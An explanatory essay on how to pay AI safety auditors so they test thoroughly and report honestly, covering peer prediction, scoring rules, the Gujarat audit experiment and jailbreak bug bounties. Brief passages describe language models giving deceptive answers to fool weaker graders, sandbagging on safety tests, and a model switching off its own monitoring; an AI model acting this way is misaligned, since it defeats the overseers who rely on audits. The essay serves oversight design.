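Like the matching scheme, the method relies on probabilities that the developer knows and Ana roughly shares. Her estimates can differ from the developer's as long as they fall on the right sides of 0.368. Later methods don't require the developer to know the prior.

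Her signal must also change what she expects from Ben. Miller and colleagues call this stochastic relevance and prove that, in their model, it fails only by coincidence. But even when it holds, the incentive to be truthful can be weak. If each auditor were right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the two forecasts would be 0.455 and 0.429, and a lie would cost Ana $1.35 instead of $140. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, where the judgements that most need an incentive may be those on which auditors do only slightly better than chance.

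Truthful reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that if Ana and Ben each expect the other to be honest, either one loses money by deviating. Other equilibria can exist, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that some typically pay more than honesty. Here, two auditors who always report a clear receive $889 each, while two honest ones average $595.

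The last assumption is that auditors are risk neutral. Ana gets a certain $500 for reporting a flag, while reporting a clear is a gamble. If every payment is raised by $170 so that none is negative, an auditor who saw a clear can choose between a certain $670 for a false flag and a 76 per cent chance of $1,059 for the truth. The gamble is worth $810 on average. But if she values money by its square root, a common way to model caution, the gamble is worth only as much to her as a certain $619, so she falsely reports a flag.

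A lottery can remove this temptation. The developer offers one fixed prize, and the score determines Ana's chance of winning it. In the example, a flag report wins 63 per cent of the time, and a clear report wins if Ben also reports a clear. If Ana finds a clear, reporting it honestly gives her a 76 per cent chance of winning instead of 63 per cent. If she finds a flag, honesty gives her a 63 per cent chance instead of 50 per cent. However cautious she is, she prefers the better chance of the same prize. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proves that such lotteries work for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. But the lottery adds luck to the payment, so the payment reflects the quality of the auditor's work less closely.

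### Paying auditors to look

Miller and colleagues prove that whatever a test costs, the developer can scale up the payments enough to make testing and honest reporting Ana's best choice, provided that Ben does the same. Multiplying every payment by the same number leaves the ranking of her reports unchanged but increases the value of being informed, because an auditor who has tested the model makes better forecasts on average.

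Without testing, Ana puts the chance of a flag from Ben at 0.32. This is below 0.368, so she would report a clear and expect $550. Testing raises her expected pay to $595. The extra $45 is far less than the $600 testing costs her, so the developer would have to multiply the payments by about 13.4 to cover that cost.

Ana would report a clear without testing, so her test earns her money only when it produces a flag, which happens with probability 0.32. Hiding a flag must therefore cost her at least $600 / 0.32 = $1,875. The matching scheme has to meet the same figure, which is why its multiplier is 3.75. The figure would be $60,000 if tests produced a flag only 1 per cent of the time. If auditors were right only 60 per cent of the time, the developer would have to multiply the quadratic payments by about 1,000.

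Larger payments also help against side interests. The prospect of $300 in future work won't persuade Ana to hide a flag if doing so costs her $1,875. Miller and colleagues warn that a developer who raises payments for this reason may get more effort than it wants, because the same multiplier controls both payments and effort. They also extend the method to auditors who decide how many tests to run. Under fairly standard conditions on costs and the value of extra tests, for any number of tests there is a multiplier that makes running that number the auditor's best choice.

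The developer can subtract a fixed sum from every payment without weakening these incentives, so the average payment can stay small even with a large multiplier, though the auditor may then lose money in some outcomes. Shared beliefs can also help the developer keep to a fixed budget, as in the expected-externality mechanism, which pays each participant the average effect of her report on the others.

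All this motivates Ana to work only if she expects Ben to work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is an equilibrium if all three give it. But if the forecasters know that one of them always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, the only equilibrium is for all three to answer 500 million. A developer could try to create this situation by including one auditor whom the others know to be thorough.

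### A test on language models

In January 2026 peer prediction got a large trial with AI models in place of human reporters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, wanted to evaluate and train language models that are more capable than whatever is supervising them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target) before and after reading another's (the source). The source scores

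log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The procedure then repeats this for the other pairs of participants. Under this formula, Ana would score 0.45 when she and Ben both report a flag, 0.12 when both report a clear, and −0.31 when they differ. If Ben is honest, she would average 0.03 by being honest and slightly less than zero by always reporting a clear. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) proposes a related way to oversee AI that bases scores on how much information two reports share.

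Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains and consulted the correct answers only to measure the results. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

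In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues instructed some participants to give false but convincing answers. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction still distinguished honest from deceptive participants when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

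The scores were much less reliable for single answers. Their correlation with correctness was at best 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, and was −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, while direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. The correlation between a domain's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An audit includes technical questions, such as whether an attack on a model works, which the developer can usually check by repeating the attack. It also includes looser judgements, such as whether the model is safe enough to release. Peer prediction may be weakest on these judgements, where the developer has no alternative.

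The advantage of honesty also depends on how many other participants are honest. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert was more robust to deception, with mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

The method's first theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. A second theorem allows priors to differ and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not work as well against today's far more capable models.

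### What carries over to human auditors

The scoring formula doesn't depend on who writes the answers. Typical answers in these experiments were 300 to 1,000 words long, so a developer could plausibly use the formula to score whole audit reports, not just a choice between "flag" and "clear".

The results are weaker evidence about incentives. Training changes a model through many thousands of scored answers, whether or not the model understands the score. An auditor may do only a few audits a year, and the payment rule influences her only if she understands it or trusts someone who does. The deceptive participants were instructed to deceive, so the evaluation experiments tested whether scores can detect lies, not whether payments can prevent them. None of the models had to decide whether a $600 test was worth running, which is central to the case for paying human auditors by comparing their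 reports.

The evidence from experiments with people is mixed. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. They paid one group for accuracy about outcomes and another for predicting the forecasts of a separate panel, and gave the third no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. According to Lehmann, the study had 1,284 participants, and the panel members were "superforecasters" with strong track records. Lehmann suggests that participants may have treated the panel's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Ana has no such reason to defer to Ben, who is no more accurate than she is.

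Kong and colleagues describe a less encouraging experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task required almost no effort, so the experiment did not test the flat fee's main weakness, which is that it doesn't reward effort. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these schemes for practical use yet, mainly because most are too complicated for respondents to follow.

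Professional auditors also know more than they report. Suppose Ana finds a flaw with a technique that Ben doesn't use, so she puts the chance that he will report a flag at 0.3. Reporting her flag still earns $500, but reporting a clear now earns $572 on average. The scheme pays her more to hide a flaw that Ben is likely to miss, which is the finding the developer most needs. Miller and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested asking auditors for any other information that would help predict a colleague's report. For example, Ana could describe her technique, and the developer could then lower its forecast of a flag from Ben.

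A newer method, described in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), collects less information from each person. People rank several items and are paid for each pair that a colleague puts in the same order. Auditors could rank five versions of a model by how dangerous they are, even if each auditor had seen far more than a ranking can express. Ranking honestly is then best for Ana, even if she is cautious, provided that Ben is more likely to agree than disagree with her about every pair, whatever else she has seen. This condition can also fail, for example when Ana considers one version the most dangerous because of a flaw that she knows Ben's tools overlook.

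## The case for a fixed fee, random assignment and checks

Scoring rules and peer prediction are meant to outweigh an auditor's outside interests with money. Many people who work on AI audits would rather remove those interests. They want the auditor to earn the same fee whatever she finds, and someone other than the developer to choose and pay her.

A fixed fee is dominant-strategy truthful in the weak sense because Ana earns the same whether she flags the model or clears it. She therefore never loses money by being honest, whatever she believes about the model or about Ben.

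But a fixed fee doesn't offset a side interest, such as the $300 in future work that a grateful developer might give Ana for reporting a clear. A premium for flags could offset it only if whoever set the premium knew roughly what she stood to gain. The other remedy is to remove the side interest by having a third party draw the developer's next auditor by lot. Ana's report then can't win her the job, so even a slight dislike of lying is enough to keep her honest.

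Random assignment doesn't make Ana run the tests, so reformers usually add checks on her work. The best evidence for combining a fixed fee, random assignment and checks comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose her certificate.

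*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the market that developed under these rules. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as INR 10,000 (about $200), and the average price was about INR 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly INR 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

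With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants that had to use private auditors in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the others in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
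| Fee per audit | About INR 24,000 on average | INR 45,000 in the first year; INR 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeats of 20 per cent of readings |

Engineering colleges repeated the measurements, in what were called back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors. Auditors knew that each visit had a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, but not which visits the colleges would check.

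Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors had reported particulate matter from chimneys as within the legal limit at 93 per cent of these plants, and in a narrow band just below the limit at 73 per cent. The colleges found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit and 19 per cent in the band. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

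Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, to about one reading in twenty. The reform did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit. An influx of better auditors can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the new system.

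Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants just over a limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 50 per cent over.

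The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

Extra government inspections achieved less. A parallel experiment raised the number of inspections from about two to four a year. In preliminary results, inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*).

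### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks a fifth of the readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Without checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee and go on inventing readings, or share the money with the plant.

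The cost estimates support this last point. Honest work cost an auditor about INR 26,000 more per plant than inventing the readings, while the new system paid about INR 21,000 more than the old one. On average, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them ended up about INR 5,000 worse off per plant. One who kept inventing them gained the full INR 21,000, unless a back-check exposed her and she lost later work. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but it can't by itself have made honest work more profitable than inventing readings.

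The best evidence for a fixed fee with checks comes from the first year, when every auditor in the new system received INR 45,000 however accurate she was. These auditors already reported higher pollution than those in the old system, although they may have expected the organisers to drop anyone whose readings looked false. Advocates of fixed fees should be careful about citing the 80 per cent fall in false compliance, because it comes from the last season of the second year, when pay depended on accuracy.

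The second-year formula ranked auditors by the average difference between their readings and the back-checks across pollutants. The least accurate quarter received INR 35,000 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the most accurate half INR 52,500, so the average stayed at INR 45,000. The formula did not favor high or low readings. But it rewarded accuracy relative to other auditors, so the same quality of work could earn INR 40,000 among careful colleagues and INR 52,500 among careless ones.

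The theory is more complicated for pay by rank than for a fixed fee. To rank well, an auditor must report a reading within a certain distance of the back-check, and that distance depends on how accurate her colleagues are. If the back-check is equally likely to fall above or below her own measurement, and small gaps are more likely than large ones, reporting that measurement gives her the best chance at any distance, so honesty is her best strategy whatever the others do. If pollution has occasional spikes, the gaps are lopsided, and the best figure to report can depend on how accurate she expects her colleagues to be.

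When the ranking began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the accuracy pay had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the rest because every auditor in the new system came under the ranking at the same time. The organisers had also applied the formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, and a poor score may have made some auditors more careful even without the money.

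### Proposals for AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor's payment should not depend on her results. They don't think this is enough, because she may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. They want the industry to move away from auditors' direct financial dependence on the companies they audit before the sector grows much further, and ask for progress by the end of 2026.

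They list other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy. Insurers and regulators interest them most, because both have reasons to want an accurate assessment. But they don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues propose limits on conflicts of interest. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and an audit firm should avoid depending on one client for a material part of its revenue. Other professions often set that threshold at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher one, because so few companies develop the most capable models.

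The Federation of American Scientists published a more definite plan on 28 September 2026. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in fee on the industry, that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it would have the government oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself.

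Like the Gujarat reform, the plan stops the company being audited from choosing its auditor or paying it directly. The closest equivalent to the back-checks is government oversight of the auditing firms, and its value would depend heavily on whether the overseers repeated tests or only read reports. A more obvious difference is that developers opt in by paying a fee. A plant that the researchers randomly selected for the new system couldn't go back to choosing its own auditor, but a developer that expected a bad report from a neutral auditor might not join.

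Other proposals change who pays the auditor without involving a federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, which would set minimum qualifications for assessors and a list of approved methods. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when assessing risk. An insurer has a strong reason to find out about losses it would have to pay for, but less reason to care about a catastrophe whose costs would far exceed the policy's limit.

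Current policy lets developers choose their auditors. Stan reports that, under the accord with the White House, six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Brundage and colleagues had hoped for progress on alternatives by the same date.

A lottery would be harder to run for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of the most capable models. Their organisations also specialise, with Apollo Research, for example, concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A draw among all of them would often pick an auditor with the wrong skills. A draw within one specialism might have only one or two candidates, who could expect to be assigned to the same developer again. The developer would no longer control their next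 contract, but they might still hope for a job there.

### Paying for vigilance

Economists who favour peer prediction object that a fixed fee rewards idleness, and the old system in Gujarat suggests that many auditors in Ana's position would skip the tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, look for a payment that is close to a fixed fee but doesn't reward idleness.

They model a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. These regulators do much the same work as auditors but can also slow a company down. Each chooses between thorough work, which is expensive, and cursory work, which detects nothing. The companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and others are safe only when the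 regulator is thorough.

The government can pay every regulator a flat amount, or pay a bounty only to a regulator who catches an unsafe company. It can also use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, where it pays every regulator but takes the payment back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that she missed.

In the main example, the payment is 1.2 times the extra cost of thorough work, and a thorough regulator catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6. If Ana is the regulator and thorough work costs her an extra $600, the payment is $720. Her average profits are as follows, with thorough work first and cursory work second.

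| How the companies behave | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | $120 / $720 | −$600 / $0 | $120 / $720 |
| Always unsafe | $120 / $720 | −$168 / $0 | −$341 / $0 |
| Safe only if Ana is thorough | $120 / $720 | −$600 / $0 | $120 / $0 |

Thorough work pays Ana better only when she works under vigilant incentives and the companies respond to what she does, which is also when her work does the most good. The bounty fails there because companies behave well whenever she is thorough, so she finds nothing and earns nothing. A bounty above $1,000 would make thorough work pay when companies are always unsafe, but no bounty helps when her thoroughness has already deterred them from unsafe behavior.

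For vigilant incentives to work in that case, the payment g must satisfy

g > c / (1 − p²),

where c is the extra cost of thorough work and p is the chance that a cursory regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. The square is there because companies compete in pairs and the regulator has to catch both. With p = 0, Ana needs more than $600, and with p = 0.5 she needs more than $800.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Regulators gave up thorough work under the bounty, but many, though not all, adopted it under vigilant incentives where society would gain from safer development. Once companies had become safe out of habit, cursory work paid regulators $720 and thorough work paid $120, so some regulators grew lax and unsafe companies returned. A larger payment would keep more regulators thorough, but in the model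 it also slows down companies whose risks are too small to justify the delay.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the government discovers every problem a cursory regulator misses. If it discovered only half of them, Ana would keep her $720 half the time and average $360 from cursory work, so the payment would have to exceed $1,200 to make her thorough. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that knows the latest systems well and can monitor companies independently, but such a government would already have much of the expertise it was trying to hire.

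The model also assumes that a company can choose to be safe, and that a company that does so has no flaws to find. Real developers can take every reasonable precaution and still train an AI system with a flaw they don't know about. Bounty hunters could still earn a living by finding such flaws, so the case against bounties is weaker for accidental flaws than for deliberate corner-cutting.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Ana loses the payment only for missing something, so she could keep it by flagging every AI model without testing any. Someone would have to check her flags as well as her clears, just as the colleges in Gujarat checked both high and low readings. With that addition, vigilant incentives are no longer strictly a fixed fee, because Ana's pay depends on how her report compares with later evidence.

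### Pollution readings and judgements about models

The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlets and by the same standard procedures, and the law set a number to compare the readings with. AI auditors rarely have such definite measures or standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the systems also evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. A check ten days after an audit might test a different version of the model.

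Even a perfect check would not make the Gujarat ranking work for Ana and Ben. Suppose a clearinghouse ranked auditors by how often their reports turned out to be correct. An honest auditor with Ana's accuracy would be right 80 per cent of the time, but so would an auditor who called every model safe without examining it, because 80 per cent of the models are safe. If only 10 per cent of models were unsafe, the idle auditor would be right 90 per cent of the time and would outrank the honest one. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading just below the limit ran a much greater risk, because more than 40 per cent of readings at plants in the old system were over the limit and the formula counted the size of each error.

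Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar problem in AI called sandbagging, where a system deliberately underperforms on a test to avoid triggering a safety threshold. An unannounced visit can expose a plant that does this, but a check may miss a sandbagging model because the model may underperform on the check too.

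Checks can still cover the part of an audit that most resembles taking a pollution reading. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures and evidence in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce the work. If the developer keeps a copy of the model Ana tested, a checker can rerun a random fifth of her tests to see whether she ran them and reported the results correctly. This would catch invented results, but it would not show whether she chose the right tests or whether the model is safe enough to release.

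## Can the finding be checked later?

When a checker reruns Ana's tests, the result doesn't depend on what she or Ben reported. If the developer bases her pay on whether her report matches that result, as in the earlier scheme that paid $1,000 for a correct flag and $500 for a correct clear, honesty is best for her whatever Ben does. If she reports a probability instead, the developer can use a scoring rule to make honesty best for her.

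### Betting on a follow-up test

Suppose the developer plans a follow-up test of whether the model switches off its own monitoring when it gets the chance, and asks Ana how likely the test is to find this behaviour. To get an honest answer, the developer can offer her a long row of small bets, each of which pays the same prize if the test finds the behaviour. The first bet is free, the last costs as much as the prize, and the price rises evenly in between. If Ana thinks the chance is 0.3, she expects to gain on average from every bet that costs less than 30 per cent of the prize and to lose on every bet that costs more. She therefore buys the first 30 per cent of the bets, and the developer can read her probability from where she stops.

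Let the prizes for the whole row add up to 2 points. If Ana stops at x, she wins 2x when the test finds the behaviour, and her bets cost x² in total. Her payment is therefore

2sx − x²,

where s is 1 if the test finds the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. This is a quadratic scoring rule. If she believes the chance is p, she expects

2px − x² = p² − (p − x)².

The last term is the penalty for a false report, and it is zero only when x = p. The rule that scored Ana's forecast of Ben's report differs from this one only by a factor of two and an added amount she can't influence.

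At $100,000 a point, Ana's payments for a risk that she puts at 0.3 are as follows.

| Ana's stated probability | Payment if the test finds the behaviour | Payment if it doesn't | Average she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $51,000 | −$9,000 | $9,000 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ana loses $9,000 if she understates the risk as zero. This calculation doesn't depend on Ben's report or on the developer's opinion of how common unsafe models are. The sceptical Ana, who would have hidden a flag under the matching scheme, reports the probability she believes here, though it is lower than her colleagues would report.

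The penalty does little to deter small lies because it grows with the square of the error. Saying 0.29 instead of 0.3 costs Ana only $10. If each percentage point she takes off the stated risk brings her $100 in future work, her most profitable report is 0.25, which gains her $500 and costs her $250 in penalty. The developer would have to raise the scale to $500,000 to keep her within one percentage point of the truth.

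### Checking only some of the reports

Follow-up tests are expensive, so the developer may want to run them on one report in ten and pay a fixed fee for the rest. Understating a risk of 0.3 as zero then costs Ana $900 on average. Raising the scale to $1,000,000 brings that average loss back to $9,000, and in general the developer has to divide the scale by the chance of a check. But with the larger scale, an honest report of 0.3 loses her $90,000 if the developer checks it and finds nothing.

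Such large gambles matter because the rule assumes that Ana is risk neutral. Even at the original scale, with a fixed $100,000 added so that she can't lose money, she would state about 0.26 instead of 0.3 if she valued money by its square root. Paying her in chances of winning one prize, as in peer prediction, removes this distortion.

Ana's report must also not affect the test result. Suppose the developer repairs the model whenever she puts the risk above 0.25. The follow-up test will then find nothing, so she is certain to lose $9,000 if she honestly reports 0.3. If she reports 0.25 instead, the developer doesn't repair the model, and she expects to earn $8,750. The developer can remove this incentive to understate the risk by running the follow-up test on a saved copy of the original model.

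Making the chance of a check depend on the report causes similar trouble. A developer would probably want to check alarming reports more often. If it checks each report with a probability equal to the stated risk, and pays the same fixed fee for the rest, an auditor who believes the risk is 0.3 does best to report 0.4. Her score is positive on average, so she exaggerates the risk to get more checks.

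Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, found a way to check alarming reports more often without this side effect. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest only some of them. In one of their schemes, the chance of a check equals the report x, an unchecked report earns ¼ + x, and a checked one earns 2s − ¾. The average is

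x(2p − ¾) + (1 − x)(¼ + x) = ¼ + 2px − x²,

which is the quadratic rule plus a constant. At $100,000 a point, Ana's report of 0.3 earns $55,000 if the developer doesn't check it. If it does, she receives $125,000 when the test finds the behaviour and loses $75,000 when it doesn't. Her average is $34,000, compared with a certain $25,000 for saying zero. The lie still costs $9,000, although the developer tests only 30 per cent of such reports.

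Meir and colleagues need fewer checks when a check reveals the truth for certain, as it may when the question is whether Ana ran the tests she says she ran. Suppose the developer pays $1,000 for a full set of agreed tests and proportionately less for part of one, but pays $600 without checking to anyone who claims 60 per cent or less. It checks a claim of 90 per cent one time in three and pays nothing if the claim is false. A false claim of 90 per cent then earns $600 on average, which is no more than Ana would get by telling the truth. If the developer could also fine her $1,000, it would need to check only 16 per cent of such claims. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme meeting their conditions, which include never punishing an honest person, can use fewer checks without overpaying people more. If grades followed the distribution of American SAT scores, a teacher who could not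 impose fines would retest 20 per cent of students and inflate grades by less than 5 per cent on average.

This cheaper scheme works poorly when checks are noisy. AI models often respond differently to the same prompt, so an honest auditor's result may fail to reappear by chance, and a rule that punishes every mismatch would punish her too. The scheme with the ¼ and ¾ tolerates noise but sometimes makes auditors pay. Meir and colleagues conjecture that, if nobody may lose money, a developer with noisy checks can do no better than choosing at random between checking everyone and checking no one. Their conjecture concerns schemes that pay people roughly what they claim to be worth. A developer buying a probability estimate doesn't need to pay Ana more for reporting a higher probability, so it can avoid the difficulty by paying a fixed fee for unchecked reports.

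### Spot checks or peer prediction

A check can also give Ana a reason to run the tests. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies students who grade each other's work while teaching assistants regrade some of it. Its rule rewards a grader for agreeing with the assistant, minus the agreement she would reach by luck. Under this rule, Ana earns a sum if her report on a checked model is right, and loses the same sum if her report on a second model happens to match the result for a third. An auditor who calls every model safe gains and loses that sum equally often, so her average payment is zero.

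If the sum is $15,625, Ana is right 80 per cent of the time when she tests and reports honestly, and would match by luck 61 per cent of the time. The difference earns her an average of $3,000 per check. The tests cost her $600, so the developer has to check at least 600 / 3,000, or 20 per cent, of the models she audits, and can pay a fixed fee for the rest. Testing and reporting honestly is then best for Ana whatever Ben does.

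Gao and colleagues show that replacing the fixed fee with peer prediction can increase the need for checks, even though Ben's reports are free information. Suppose the developer uses the matching scheme for unchecked models, and Ben reports a clear every time without testing. Ana then loses $1,000 in peer payments whenever she honestly reports a flag on one of those models. The checks have to make up for this loss as well as her costs, so they must cover 28 per cent of models instead of 20. If Ben always reports a flag, they must cover 45 per cent.

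Gao and colleagues prove a general version, under fairly natural conditions, for every scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing the graders' probabilities. The result doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' method, which does require knowing them. The proof also relies on a worthless signal that everyone can see without effort, such as the length of an essay. The developer's own safety report is a similar signal for Ana and Ben, because both could repeat what it says.

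How much the result counts against peer prediction depends on what the developer wants from it. Gao and colleagues ask how many checks make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. A developer that accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several may need no checks, but it then has to hope that its auditors choose that one. Gao and colleagues also ignore the cost of the payments, since grades cost a teacher nothing. Still, a developer that can check a fifth of its auditors' work has little reason to add a peer payment. Gao and colleagues had already used spot checks with a fixed reward for three years in a large class, and they say the system worked well.

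### Findings that come with proof

Some findings carry their own evidence. An auditor who has a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can show it to the developer or keep it to herself, but one who has no such prompt can't invent a working one. The earlier proof that Ana's pay can't depend on her report needed two inequalities, one to stop her from hiding a flag and one to stop her from making one up. If every flag has to come with a working attack, the developer needs only the first,

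t(flag, b) ≥ t(clear, b),

and any reward for a flag satisfies it. A bounty of more than $300 is enough to outweigh $300 in future work, whatever Ana believes about the model or about Ben.

AI developers' bounties work this way. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each novel "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules whatever the question. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a guarded model and a set of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward in a similar private programme from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

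OpenAI and Anthropic can both check a submission by running it. OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to reappear at least half the time in its public safety bounty, which covers attacks that hijack an AI agent. Anthropic's separate security bounty pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Chance can still affect whether an attack meets OpenAI's threshold. If a checker made ten attempts, an attack that works 60 per cent of the time would fall short about once in six.

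### What bounties leave open

A bounty doesn't pay for the finding that a model is safe, and the lack of a report is poor evidence of safety because an outside hunter doesn't have to tell the developer how long she searched, or whether she searched at all. For example, a model might have a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, which a hunter who looked for it would find 80 per cent of the time. If the hunter certainly looked and reported nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5 per cent. If there is only an even chance that she looked, it falls to about 13 per cent.

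Hunters may also hoard findings, because proof of a flaw keeps its value for as long as the flaw survives. A hunter who expects a higher reward next month has a reason to wait. OpenAI reduced this temptation when it raised its security bounties in November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the company applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. If hunters expect the same treatment next time, they lose no money by reporting shortly before a rise. But a hunter who expects a rise in six months still has a reason to wait. The company's new loyalty programme, which offers larger bonuses at higher tiers, could also encourage hunters to submit minor finds first and save the best one for a higher tier.

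The risk that somebody else will report the same flaw pushes hunters to hurry. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak that got all five test questions answered. Under such a rule, Ana still has no reason to hide a jailbreak once she has one, but her decision to search depends on whether Ben searches too. If searching costs her $10,000 in time and gives her an even chance of success, it is worth doing alone because her expected reward is $12,500. If Ben also searches, with the same odds and an equal chance of being first if both succeed, her expected reward falls to $9,375 and she doesn't search.

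A flaw may also affect several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that a person who discovers such a flaw usually has to report it to each company separately, on forms that require different information. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. As written, this seems to prohibit telling a rival company whose model has the same weakness.

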